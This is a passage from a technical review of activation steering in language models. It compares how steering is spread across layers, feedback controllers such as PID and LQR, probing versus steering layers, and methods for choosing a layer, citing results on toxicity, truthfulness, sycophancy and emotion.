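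Steering too many layers at full strength also damaged the text. On questions about wanting to create allies, Llama produced 30 severely degraded explanations with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The other schedule divides the strength at each of K layers by √K, which keeps the sum of squares at 1. Apart from Llama at full strength on the allies questions, no combination of trait, model and schedule produced more than 17 severely degraded explanations. The damage therefore seems to depend much more on the total steering strength than on the number of layers.

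Even the √K schedule doesn't keep the total push equal, because pushes in similar directions add up in the residual stream. Among the middle layers, where steering worked best, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya, where 1 means the same direction. For neighboring layers it reached 0.92. Four pushes of 0.5 in exactly the same direction add up to 2 if the layers pass them on unchanged, although the sum of their squares is the same as for a single push of 1. The sum of squares therefore understates how far the schedule moves the stream. The length of the final vector is no better as a warning sign, because it stayed about the same while Llama's explanations deteriorated badly.

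Nelwan and Wicaksono also tried every set of three layers for each question and used the correct answers to pick the best set. Where there was room for improvement, a third of the best sets on Llama and 61% on Aya included one of the bottom three layers, which did almost nothing, so two layers were enough in those cases. In the other cases, a third layer from the middle of the model added about 8 percentage points on Llama and 7 on Aya.

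*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) provides cleaner evidence that how steering is distributed across layers matters. With the total amount of steering fixed, a bell-shaped distribution over the layers made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B more honest than an even or random distribution did. It also beat an even distribution over a block of layers around the best one. This fits the GPT-2 results, in which injecting equally across layers wasted effort on layers with little gain.

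A well-trained steering vector at one layer can give most of the benefit of vectors at every layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for mathematics using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an average score of 14.3% on six benchmarks. Vectors at every layer raised this to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from full fine-tuning, and the best single vector reached 40.1%. By contrast, the constant vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate a prompt worked far better at all layers than at one. How much additional layers help evidently depends on the behavior and on how good the first vector is.

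### Correcting the push along the way

Steering one layer changes the activations at later layers. If an experimenter steers layer 10, a vector calculated from unsteered activations at layer 20 may push too hard or not hard enough. One solution is to calculate the vectors in layer order, measuring the difference that remains at each layer after steering the earlier ones.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* builds on this idea with PID control, a standard method in industry whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Let r(k) be the mean activation at layer k for the wanted behavior minus the mean for the unwanted one, after any earlier steering. The push at layer k is

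u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where K_p, K_i and K_d are constants. Ordinary difference-in-means steering has only the first term, which responds to the current error. It can leave a permanent error behind. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the error and the controller always removes half of what it measures. The error settles at 2, where the controller removes exactly as much as the next layer adds. The second term sums past errors, so it keeps growing until the error is gone. It can also overshoot, and the third term reduces this by reacting to how fast the error is changing.

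Proportional control left an error, adding a second term removed the error but caused overshoot, and adding a third reduced the overshoot. The experimenters saw this pattern in a randomly initialized model with 150 layers and in a pretrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

They then tried to reduce toxic continuations. Steering with vectors calculated in order lowered the toxic share from 4.17% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B. PID Steering lowered it further, to 0.51% and 0.72%, but these further reductions are about as large as the variation between runs. On both models, calculating the vectors in order reduced toxicity more than adding PID Steering's two extra terms did.

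Despite its name, PID Steering doesn't react to the conversation at hand. Skifstad and colleagues point out that it calculates its pushes in advance, which makes it open-loop in practice. Their own method, Activation-LQR, measures the activations during every forward pass. At layer k it adds

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·z_k) K_k v_k

Here z_k is the current last-token activation and v_k is the concept direction, so v_k·z_k measures how much of the concept is present. The target β*_k is a chosen number λ times the distance between the two class means at that layer, so it adjusts to the layer's scale. If the target is 5 and v_k·z_k is 3, the steering vector is 2K_k v_k, and it becomes zero when v_k·z_k reaches 5.

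The matrix K_k contains the planning. It comes from the linear quadratic regulator (the LQR of the name), which chooses the pushes that minimize the sum over all layers of

δz_kᵀ Q_k δz_k + u_kᵀ R_k u_k

where δz_k is the deviation from the target state. A larger Q makes the controller follow the target more closely, and a larger R makes it push more gently. With a single number and a layer that passes on errors unchanged, correcting an error e by u costs Q(e − u)² + Ru², and the cheapest correction is

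u = e × Q/(Q + R)

The controller removes half the error if Q = R and 90% of it if Q = 9R. In the full problem, it calculates the pushes backward from the last layer, using the Jacobians to account for how later layers will change each one.

For one fixed concept, K_k v_k is a fixed vector w_k. The push is then β*_k w_k − (v_k·z_k) w_k, which is a constant steering vector plus a rank-one change of the kind LoRA can learn. A controller derived from optimal control theory therefore has nearly the same form as a small trained adapter.

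The method uses the same matrices for every prompt, so it relies on the overlap between Jacobians from different inputs. That overlap was weakest in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, and results were similar in three other small models. Skifstad and colleagues also derived a bound on the controller's error. The part due to nonlinearity is at most proportional to the square of the deviation, so feedback helps by keeping the activations where the linear model is accurate. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the error stayed within the bound at every layer. However, the researchers estimated the bound's constants from sampled runs, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt.

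The researchers compared Activation-LQR with a PID controller that has the same targets and live measurements but doesn't use the Jacobians. They scored truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Other language models judged the answers.

| Model | Toxic continuations: unsteered | Live PID | Activation-LQR | Truthfulness score: unsteered | Live PID | Activation-LQR |
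|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

Live feedback alone removed most of the toxicity. Planning with the Jacobians helped further in most cases, but barely improved truthfulness on Llama-3-8B. In a more limited test on Llama-3.1-70B, the toxic share fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. This reduction was smaller than on the smaller models, but it shows that the method can work on models much larger than those used in most steering research.

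Steering that improved truthfulness lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7% on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 82.8% to 75.4% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Reducing toxicity barely affected MMLU accuracy on these two models. Q, R and λ also need tuning for each model, so users of an optimal controller still have to search for a good steering strength.

### From one token to a whole reply

A layer's gain on the next token can be a poor guide to its effect on a long reply. Later tokens attend to earlier positions through keys and values, which each layer computes from the vectors entering it. In a 40-layer model, a push after layer 10 changes the keys and values at that position in the 30 layers above. A push after layer 39 changes them in one layer. A push after layer 40 changes none, so it can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model outputs next. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling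 Frozen LLMs* (2025) likewise describes a steering change as spreading both up through the layers and into future tokens.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates the sideways route. The experimenters edited one MLP's output just before a model wrote a number, then removed the edit. The first digit was 1 with or without the edit, so it could not carry information about the edit, but the probabilities for what came next still differed. When they swapped the stored keys and values for the edited position in layers 30 to 35 between the edited and unedited runs, the continuations switched too.

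Sinii and colleagues found that last-layer steering, which lacks this route, still raised Qwen's mathematics score from 14.3% to 29.4%, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of that improvement. One opening word can evidently change how a model approaches a whole solution, so last-layer steering may have a large effect on a long reply. But the best middle-layer vector added about 26 points, compared with 15 for the last layer.

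We would therefore expect from the architecture that next-token measurements underrate earlier layers, but the available comparisons only hint at this. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) measured the probability of a single answer token for two differently worded versions of the same question. Removing the difference between their activations at one layer brought the probabilities closer together, with a larger effect at later layers. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 after an intervention a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 after one three quarters of the way through.

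*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) instead used a language model to score how much generated messages read like a human user's. Of the 31 layers tested, layers 11 to 13 worked best, and from layer 19 onward stronger steering brought little or no improvement. These experiments used different interventions and behaviors, so how the effect was measured may not explain the difference in results. A direct test would apply the same steering vectors in the same model and measure each layer's gain on both the next token and whole replies.

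## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read also the best one to steer?

To measure how strongly steering at a layer affects a behavior, researchers have to steer there and score the outputs. Searching every layer at several strengths can take more than a hundred runs for one behavior. Training a probe at each layer takes much less compute, so researchers often steer at the layer where a probe detects the concept most accurately, assuming that steering is also most effective there.

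Control engineers treat where to place sensors and where to place actuators as separate problems. On a guitar string the two have the same answer because vibrations travel equally well in both directions, so the point where a mode moves most is the best place both to detect it and to push it. In the one-way chain of nodes described earlier, signals travel only forward, so an actuator on the first node can affect every other node, but a sensor there picks up only that node. A sensor on the last node eventually picks up a trace of every earlier node, but an actuator there affects none of them.

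A transformer runs its layers in order, so what a probe can read after layer 10 depends on the first ten layers, while how much steering there changes the output depends on how the remaining layers process the added vector. Reading and steering are still connected, because the steering vector usually comes from activations at the same layer, and if the concept hasn't appeared there yet, the vector is mostly noise.

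### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on changing the facts a model has learned gave an early reason to doubt that the easiest layer to read is also the best one to steer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. Causal tracing first adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in this example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then copies activations from a clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most probability supposedly carry the fact.

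The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. Larger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits, though they should have if it helped to edit a fact where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally acts on this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

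ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to restore a fact under the same noise that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

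Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a fact travels through the model, but not where a change would be most effective. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that built up over five or ten others. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two older models.

### Reading a layer through the model's own output

A probe may use any pattern it finds in thousands of numbers, but the model turns its activations into words in one particular way. The logit lens, which a blogger introduced in 2020, reads an intermediate layer in that way. It takes the residual stream h at some layer and sends it straight to the matrix W_U that normally follows the last layer:

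token scores = W_U · norm(h)

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before W_U. For the prompt "2 + 5 =", the lens is right at a layer if "7" gets the highest score. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the share of prompts on which the lens is right to predict where steering will work.

On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 on all five tasks, which included arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week. It rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering toward a chosen answer worked at those late layers and had almost no effect in the middle layers. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer. The probe uses over 2,000 numbers, so it can nearly always find something that separates two groups of prompts, and small differences in its accuracy between layers therefore mean little.

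For three of the tasks, Billa compared several ways of choosing the layer, including a trained probe. The figures are the increase in the probability of the target answer:

| Task | Best possible layer | Highest lens accuracy | Highest probe accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
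| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The probe failed badly on sequences but happened to pick a good layer for arithmetic. The lens found the best layer each time, but only because Billa excluded the final one. On geography, lens accuracy was highest at the final layer, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at the best layer. Always steering the second-to-last layer would have worked nearly as well and required no measurements.

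The lens is more useful for predicting which concepts steering can change at all. Billa built 25 families of similarly worded prompts, each family with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. The comparison covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used 23 or 24 families per model. The rank correlation between a family's highest lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from the many families that scored near zero on both measures. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three of the models but was only about 0.5 on the other two.

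If the later layers pass a push on unchanged, it changes a token's score by roughly the steering vector multiplied by W_U. The lens uses the same matrix, which would explain why it works here. One failure fits this explanation. Lens accuracy for even and odd numbers reached 0.27, but "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens the steering vector promoted, and steering hardly changed its probability.

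Billa also trained a small network to correct the activations before the lens reads them. If even the corrected reading fails, the layer doesn't yet represent the answer, and Billa expects no steering method to work there. If only the corrected reading succeeds, the answer is present in a form that W_U can't use, so a difference-in-means vector should fail, though other methods might work. If the plain lens succeeds, a difference-in-means vector should work. For sequences, the corrected reading was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the plain lens was never right before layer 18.

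These three regimes are a reasonable guide for one-word answers, but they are too strict for behavior in general. The model often answers correctly, so later layers evidently can convert the information at layer 5 into a form that W_U can use. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector also worked at layer 13, well before the end of the model. In a test on refusal, Billa replaced lens accuracy with a measure of how well the steering direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across eight layers, this measure had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect.

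Billa's measure of steering efficiency takes spillover into account:

efficiency = increase in the target's probability / KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts

For sequences, efficiency was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 at layer 23 and 0.09 at layer 13. However, a tiny effect with tiny side effects can also look efficient. Steering between even and odd scored 3.4, about the same as steering between Europe and Asia, but it raised the target's probability by only 0.006, compared with 0.198 for the continents. Efficiency also depends on the steering strength, α. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to α while KL divergence grows with α², so halving α doubles the efficiency. A fair comparison between layers would hold either the effect or the divergence fixed.

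### Emotion in free text

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested whether the layer where an emotion is easiest to read is also the best one to steer. They used three open models that accept text, sound and images, and trained probes to recognize emotions at each layer. They then steered the models toward an emotion as the models wrote replies of up to 80 tokens, and had a separate classifier score the text. Each steering vector was 12% as long as the activation it changed.

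| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing (share of depth) | Best layer for steering (share of depth) | Correlation between the two across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The best probing layers are scattered over most of the network, while the best steering layers all lie between 48% and 74% of the way through it. Wang and colleagues treat this middle-to-late band as common to all three architectures, but three models are weak evidence for that. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. On MiniCPM, steering toward joy at four layers had no clear effect, so its "best" layer may be only slightly better than the others.

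The correlations are also positive, so layers that were easier to read did tend to be easier to steer. The researchers had decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. The peaks were far enough apart, but the correlations were not below 0.30. However, a peak's position is unreliable when the curve is flat near the top. On Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. The probing scores are also unusual because they measure how well a probe trained on sound or images recognizes emotion in text. A layer where an ordinary text probe works well could score poorly.

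The headline result is a 26-fold difference in steering effect on Qwen. All the tests behind it used joy and the same relative push at each steered layer:

| Layers steered | Increase in joy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 only | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 27 only (best for probing) | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

The 26 is the first result divided by the last, so it compares four pushes with one. The four-layer version takes four times the effort, measured as a sum of squares. Moving a single push from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and steering three more layers multiplies it by another 3.6. In absolute terms, the move adds 0.13 and the extra layers add 0.40. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to position, but by these numbers the extra layers contribute at least as much.

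Even the factor of 7 is unreliable, because the effect at layer 27 is about the same as the 0.019 that a random vector produced there, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. A real effect at layer 18 looks more likely after a larger test, in which the researchers steered each of the 28 layers separately and generated 100 replies per setting. Joy increased most at layer 18, by 0.194, while steering the last three layers had almost no effect. The best layer for probing was therefore a poor one to steer in this model, but the experiment can't show precisely how much worse it was than layer 18.

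Layer 27 is also the last layer, so a push there can affect the rest of the reply only through the choice of the next token. Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the logit lens. The word for the target emotion typically entered the lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. They suggest that steering works best once the concept is stable but before the model has settled on a word, and they propose a formula:

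steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The first factor requires the concept to be present, and the second requires enough later layers to act on the push. Both requirements are sensible, but θ and τ were fitted separately for each model to predict only one number, the position of the steering peak. The exact match on Qwen and the one-layer error on Phi-4 are therefore weak support for the formula. On MiniCPM the prediction was nine layers too early. No values of θ and τ could have fixed this, because accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain after the probing peak, so the formula can't put the steering peak there.

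### Why the best layer was late in one study and earlier in the other

Billa found that steering Gemma worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26 and had no effect in the middle layers. But Wang and colleagues got their best results around the middle or somewhat after it, and almost no effect at the end. Both found that trained probes were a poor guide to where to steer.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two studies measured different things. Billa evaluated a single token, so steering only had to raise that token's score, which it could do directly from just below the output matrix. Wang and colleagues evaluated whole replies, which favors the middle layers because steering there also affects later tokens through attention.

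The concepts also differ. The model works out an answer like "Thursday" for one position, where the answer takes a usable form only in the late layers, whereas an emotion runs through a whole passage. Billa also tried steering longer completions from London toward Paris. At layer 22, Gemma placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while the same method at layer 13 changed nothing. Late layers can evidently redirect a longer text when the change amounts to one word, so the length of the text can't be the only difference. The gain profiles measured on GPT-2 also differed in shape between tasks.

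A third difference is the size of the push. Billa added the raw difference between two means, while Wang and colleagues scaled every push to the size of the activation. The raw difference is often much smaller in earlier layers. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) found that the gap between empathetic and task-focused text in Phi-3-mini grew from 2.6 at layer 8 to 35.8 at layer 24. Weaker pushes may therefore explain some of the middle layers' failure in Billa's tests, although the activations at those layers are usually smaller too.

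### The best direction to read is not the best one to push

Reading and steering can come apart even within one layer. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the mean for sycophantic replies differs from the mean for honest ones by (2, 0.4). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of 0.2. The first number differs more on average but is noisy, and the second is a much more reliable sign. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives the weights

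(2/4, 0.4/0.04) = (0.5, 10)

Pushing the activations along the probe's weights changes almost only the second number. If the later layers mostly use the first number to produce the output, the push will have little effect on what the model writes, even if the probe is accurate.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. With Δμ as the difference in means and Σ as the covariance within each group, they compared directions of the form

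w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

scaled to length 1. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large one gives the ordinary difference-in-means vector. They compared the directions at the same KL divergence on unrelated sentences, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

Near the best setting for probing, a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96 to 98% of the time. With the difference in means, this fell to between 60 and 89%. But when steering truthfulness, the best probing direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probing direction steered about as well as the difference in means, and some directions between the two did better than both. When the test was repeated at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best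 probing directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

This may help explain why the effects of steering sometimes seem to fade. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. They trained probes to predict the ratings and chose layer 9, where the probes did about as well as at any other layer. When they used the probe's weights as a steering vector at a single layer, probes at that layer detected the change, but probes a few layers later did not, and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they steered seven neighboring layers, the effect lasted through to the output. Difference-in-means vectors worked even at a single layer.

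The researchers think later layers corrected the push. The push may instead have stayed in the residual stream, in a direction that neither the later layers nor their probes used. Measuring how much of the original vector remained at each later layer would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the vector's gain at that layer was close to zero, even though the probe was accurate. AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models, scores detection and steering separately, so such cases show up in its results.

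A layer that is good for probing is sometimes also good for steering. *Stories in Space* and Billa's tests used text, but *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested speech models and found that the best layers for probing and steering were far apart in one case and adjacent in another. When it steered Whisper using speakers' sex or gender, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering peaked at layer 23, with a correlation of 0.004 between the two across layers. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the peaks were at layers 13 and 12, and the correlation was 0.64.

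A better reading measure uses the steering direction itself. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the examples with and without a behavior onto the difference-in-means vector and calculate

d′ = (difference between the two means) / (standard deviation within the groups)

where the denominator combines the spread of both groups. In the two-number example, d′ is about 1 along the difference in means, while the probe's own direction would reach 2.2. Unlike a probe's accuracy, d′ also keeps rising after the two groups stop overlapping, so it can still distinguish between layers that a probe reads perfectly.

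The tests of d′ covered five behaviors, including sycophancy, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behavior and model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best achievable improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ gave 97% and took 15 runs.

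The method also worked for free text when the researchers averaged activations over the whole reply, with medians of 89% for the top layer and 100% for the top three. When they used only the reply's last token, the top layer gave just 33%. The method still failed in some cases. On Llama's multiple-choice sycophancy questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82 instead of raising it. Hundia and colleagues compare d′ with the full search but not with a fixed choice of layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the method's success comes from choosing layers by d′ and how much from searching a range where many layers work.

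## Is there one best layer to steer, and how can it be found?

Researchers often add steering vectors a little before the middle of the network. This practice comes largely from Panickssery and colleagues, who tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found that nearly the same layer worked best for all seven behaviors they tested, including sycophancy and refusal. Later work has found that the best layer varies much more between behaviors, models and even individual questions.

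### What a layer sweep measures

In a layer sweep, the experimenter computes a steering vector at each layer from the contrasting examples. They add one layer's vector at that layer with a fixed strength, run a set of test questions and record how much the probability of the behavior changes. They repeat this at every other layer and choose the layer with the largest change. Panickssery and colleagues used strengths of 1 and −1 and 50 questions per behavior, so sweeping the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model took 3,200 forward passes. This takes little compute because a multiple-choice answer needs only one pass. If each test were a 200-token reply graded by another model, the same sweep would take 640,000 passes and 3,200 grades.

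The best layer was 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter one, or 35 to 41% of the way through. The vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers. Its effect was larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13 itself, but dropped steeply around layer 17. Since a good vector works at early layers, they seem to do badly in an ordinary sweep because their own vectors are poor. In this model, examples with and without a behavior begin to separate only about a third of the way up.

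Even the good vector fails in late layers. The researchers suggest that the model has already used the abstract information by then. This is plausible because the sycophantic answer in the test is A on some questions and B on others. A sycophancy vector therefore can't work by making one letter more likely, and has to act before the model chooses a letter.

The sweep used the same strength at every layer, although the residual stream grows with depth. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the result, since some layers that did poorly might only need a different strength. They also chose the layer using the same 50 questions on which they reported the effect, which slightly inflates the effect reported for that layer.

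Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the sweep for refusal and added the 70-billion-parameter model. The peak stayed at about 40% of the depth in all three sizes. The effect shrank as the models grew, and the researchers fitted the curve

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit three points almost perfectly, so it is a poor guide to other sizes. The researchers suspect that the extra layers of a larger model drown out the vector. But they left stronger pushes to later work, so the larger models may simply need one.

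### Different questions, different layers

A sweep reports an average over questions, and the best layer on average may be a poor one for many of them. *Where to Steer* examined this with 13 behaviors, 1,000 questions for each, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. The experimenters steered each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and calculated

m(α) = log p(wanted answer) − log p(other answer)

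A question's steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits m against α. If m is −1, 0 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. A slope of 1 means each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7, and a negative slope means more strength lowers those odds. At the best fixed layer for each behavior, only about 75% of questions on Llama had a positive slope.

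The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using each question's own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

These gains are an upper bound, because the experimenters picked each layer by looking at the score they then reported. The highest of 32 scores will be above average even if no layer is better than the others. Suppose a question's steerability varied independently from layer to layer around one mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of 32 layers would then beat the mean by about 0.6, which is about half of Llama's fixed-layer score of 1.26. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so this inflation would be smaller in practice. Any real gain is useful only if someone can predict the best layer before steering.

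The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the question. On new questions of the same kind, using the predicted layers raised steerability with contrastive activation addition from 1.26 to 1.50 on Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 on Qwen (12%). This is about a third of the gain from picking the best layer with hindsight on Llama, and a seventh on Qwen. They also tested the network, without retraining it, on prompts with added text that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The gains there ranged from 12% to 47%, so at least some of the variation between questions is predictable. The network was only moderately accurate, but a layer close to the best one is often good enough.

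In the same experiments, improving the vector helped more than improving the choice of layer. L2S, which computes a separate vector for each input, scored 2.10 on Llama at a fixed layer, compared with 1.26 for the ordinary vector. Predicting the layer as well raised the score to 2.36. On Qwen, the scores were 1.49 for the ordinary vector, 1.89 for L2S and 2.07 for both together.

### Failures of search

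When a steering vector doesn't work, the experimenter may have tried it at the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that poor choices of layer and strength explain much of the unevenness in published results. Rank-1 steering is their term for adding a single vector, as most steering does. They tested 20 concepts, from apathy to a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, on models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. For each combination of layer and strength, a language model graded the steered model's text, and the researchers converted the grades to a score from 0 to 100.

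Some concepts scored well across many combinations of layer and strength, while others worked only in a narrow range that a fixed default would probably miss. The largest model has 80 layers, so testing each one at nine strengths would mean 720 settings per concept, each requiring a new batch of graded text. The researchers instead allowed 50 trials and used Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next setting from the results so far. It found good settings more reliably than testing layers at fixed intervals with the same number of trials.

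They then used activations to narrow the search. At each layer, they computed 500 differences between the activation under a prompt that asks for the concept and the activation under one that asks for its opposite, both taken at the prompt's last token. They measured how well these differences agree on a direction by the average cosine similarity between pairs. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, but in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, restricting the search noticeably hurt the result, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

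The "best score" here is the best that the same run found. On the largest model, 50 trials cover 7% of the settings, so a full sweep might do better by an unknown amount.

Better searching can't solve the whole problem either. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

granularity = (average agreement within a question) / (average agreement over all pairs)

If the directions from different prompts have a similarity of 0.8 when the question is the same but only 0.4 overall, the granularity is 0.8/0.4 = 2, and the concept's direction depends on what the user asked. A single average vector then only partly matches the direction for each question. If two questions have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. The search took longer for concepts with higher granularity (a correlation of 0.44) and ended with lower scores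 (−0.46). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each. Some concepts are evidently harder to steer with one vector at any layer, which fits the finding that questions differ in their best layer.

### Choosing a layer without testing them all

In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to choose the layer without steering tests. At each layer, they rescale the activations so that every number in the stream has the same spread, then take the difference between the two versions of each example. They treat these differences as points and find the shortest set of straight lines that connects them all. They choose the layer where the total length of these lines is greatest.

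Rewarding longer lines is odd, because the steering vector is the average of those points, and moving all the points together changes the average but not the lines. If we ignore the rescaling and treat each difference as a single number, differences of 4, 5 and 6 give a total length of 2, while −5, 0 and 5 give 10, even though their steering vector is zero. The rescaling doesn't help, because the researchers prove that a wider separation between the two groups can only lower the score. One version of the rule also sets every difference to length 1, so it selects layers where the differences point in many directions, whereas Robertson and colleagues look for layers where they point in similar directions.

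The tests covered six personality traits and five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the average probabilities of the wanted answer when steering one layer:

| How the layer was chosen | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Random layer | 76.6% |
| Best separation between the two groups | 76.5% |
| LayerNavigator (separation plus agreement in direction) | 77.7% |
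| TopoSteer, main version | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, all differences at length 1 | 79.2% |

Choosing by separation alone did no better than chance, which is more evidence against steering where a concept is easiest to read. The other gaps are small. On Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, no rule improved on the unsteered model by even one point, so those two models are hardly useful for comparing rules. Nguyen and colleagues count 10 wins over LayerNavigator in 15 comparisons with one, two or three steered layers, but they take the better of their two versions each time. The main version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

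The length-1 version's lead comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-3B. When steering three layers of this model toward conscientiousness, the length-1 version selected layers 33 to 35, at the end of the network, and the wanted answer reached 84.9%. LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. Steering so close to the output adds nearly the same amount to the score of "Yes" on every question, but "Yes" is the wanted answer to only about half of them. The improvement may therefore come from correcting a bias toward "Yes" or "No", without changing how conscientious the model is.

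Another approach is to measure the effect of steering at every layer but with a cheaper test. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this on Llama-3.1-8B. To find layers for deception, they showed the model an honest dialogue, steered only the tokens of that dialogue, and asked whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. With P as the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the effect of steering is

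(P for steered honest dialogues − P for honest ones) / (P for deceptive ones − P for honest ones)

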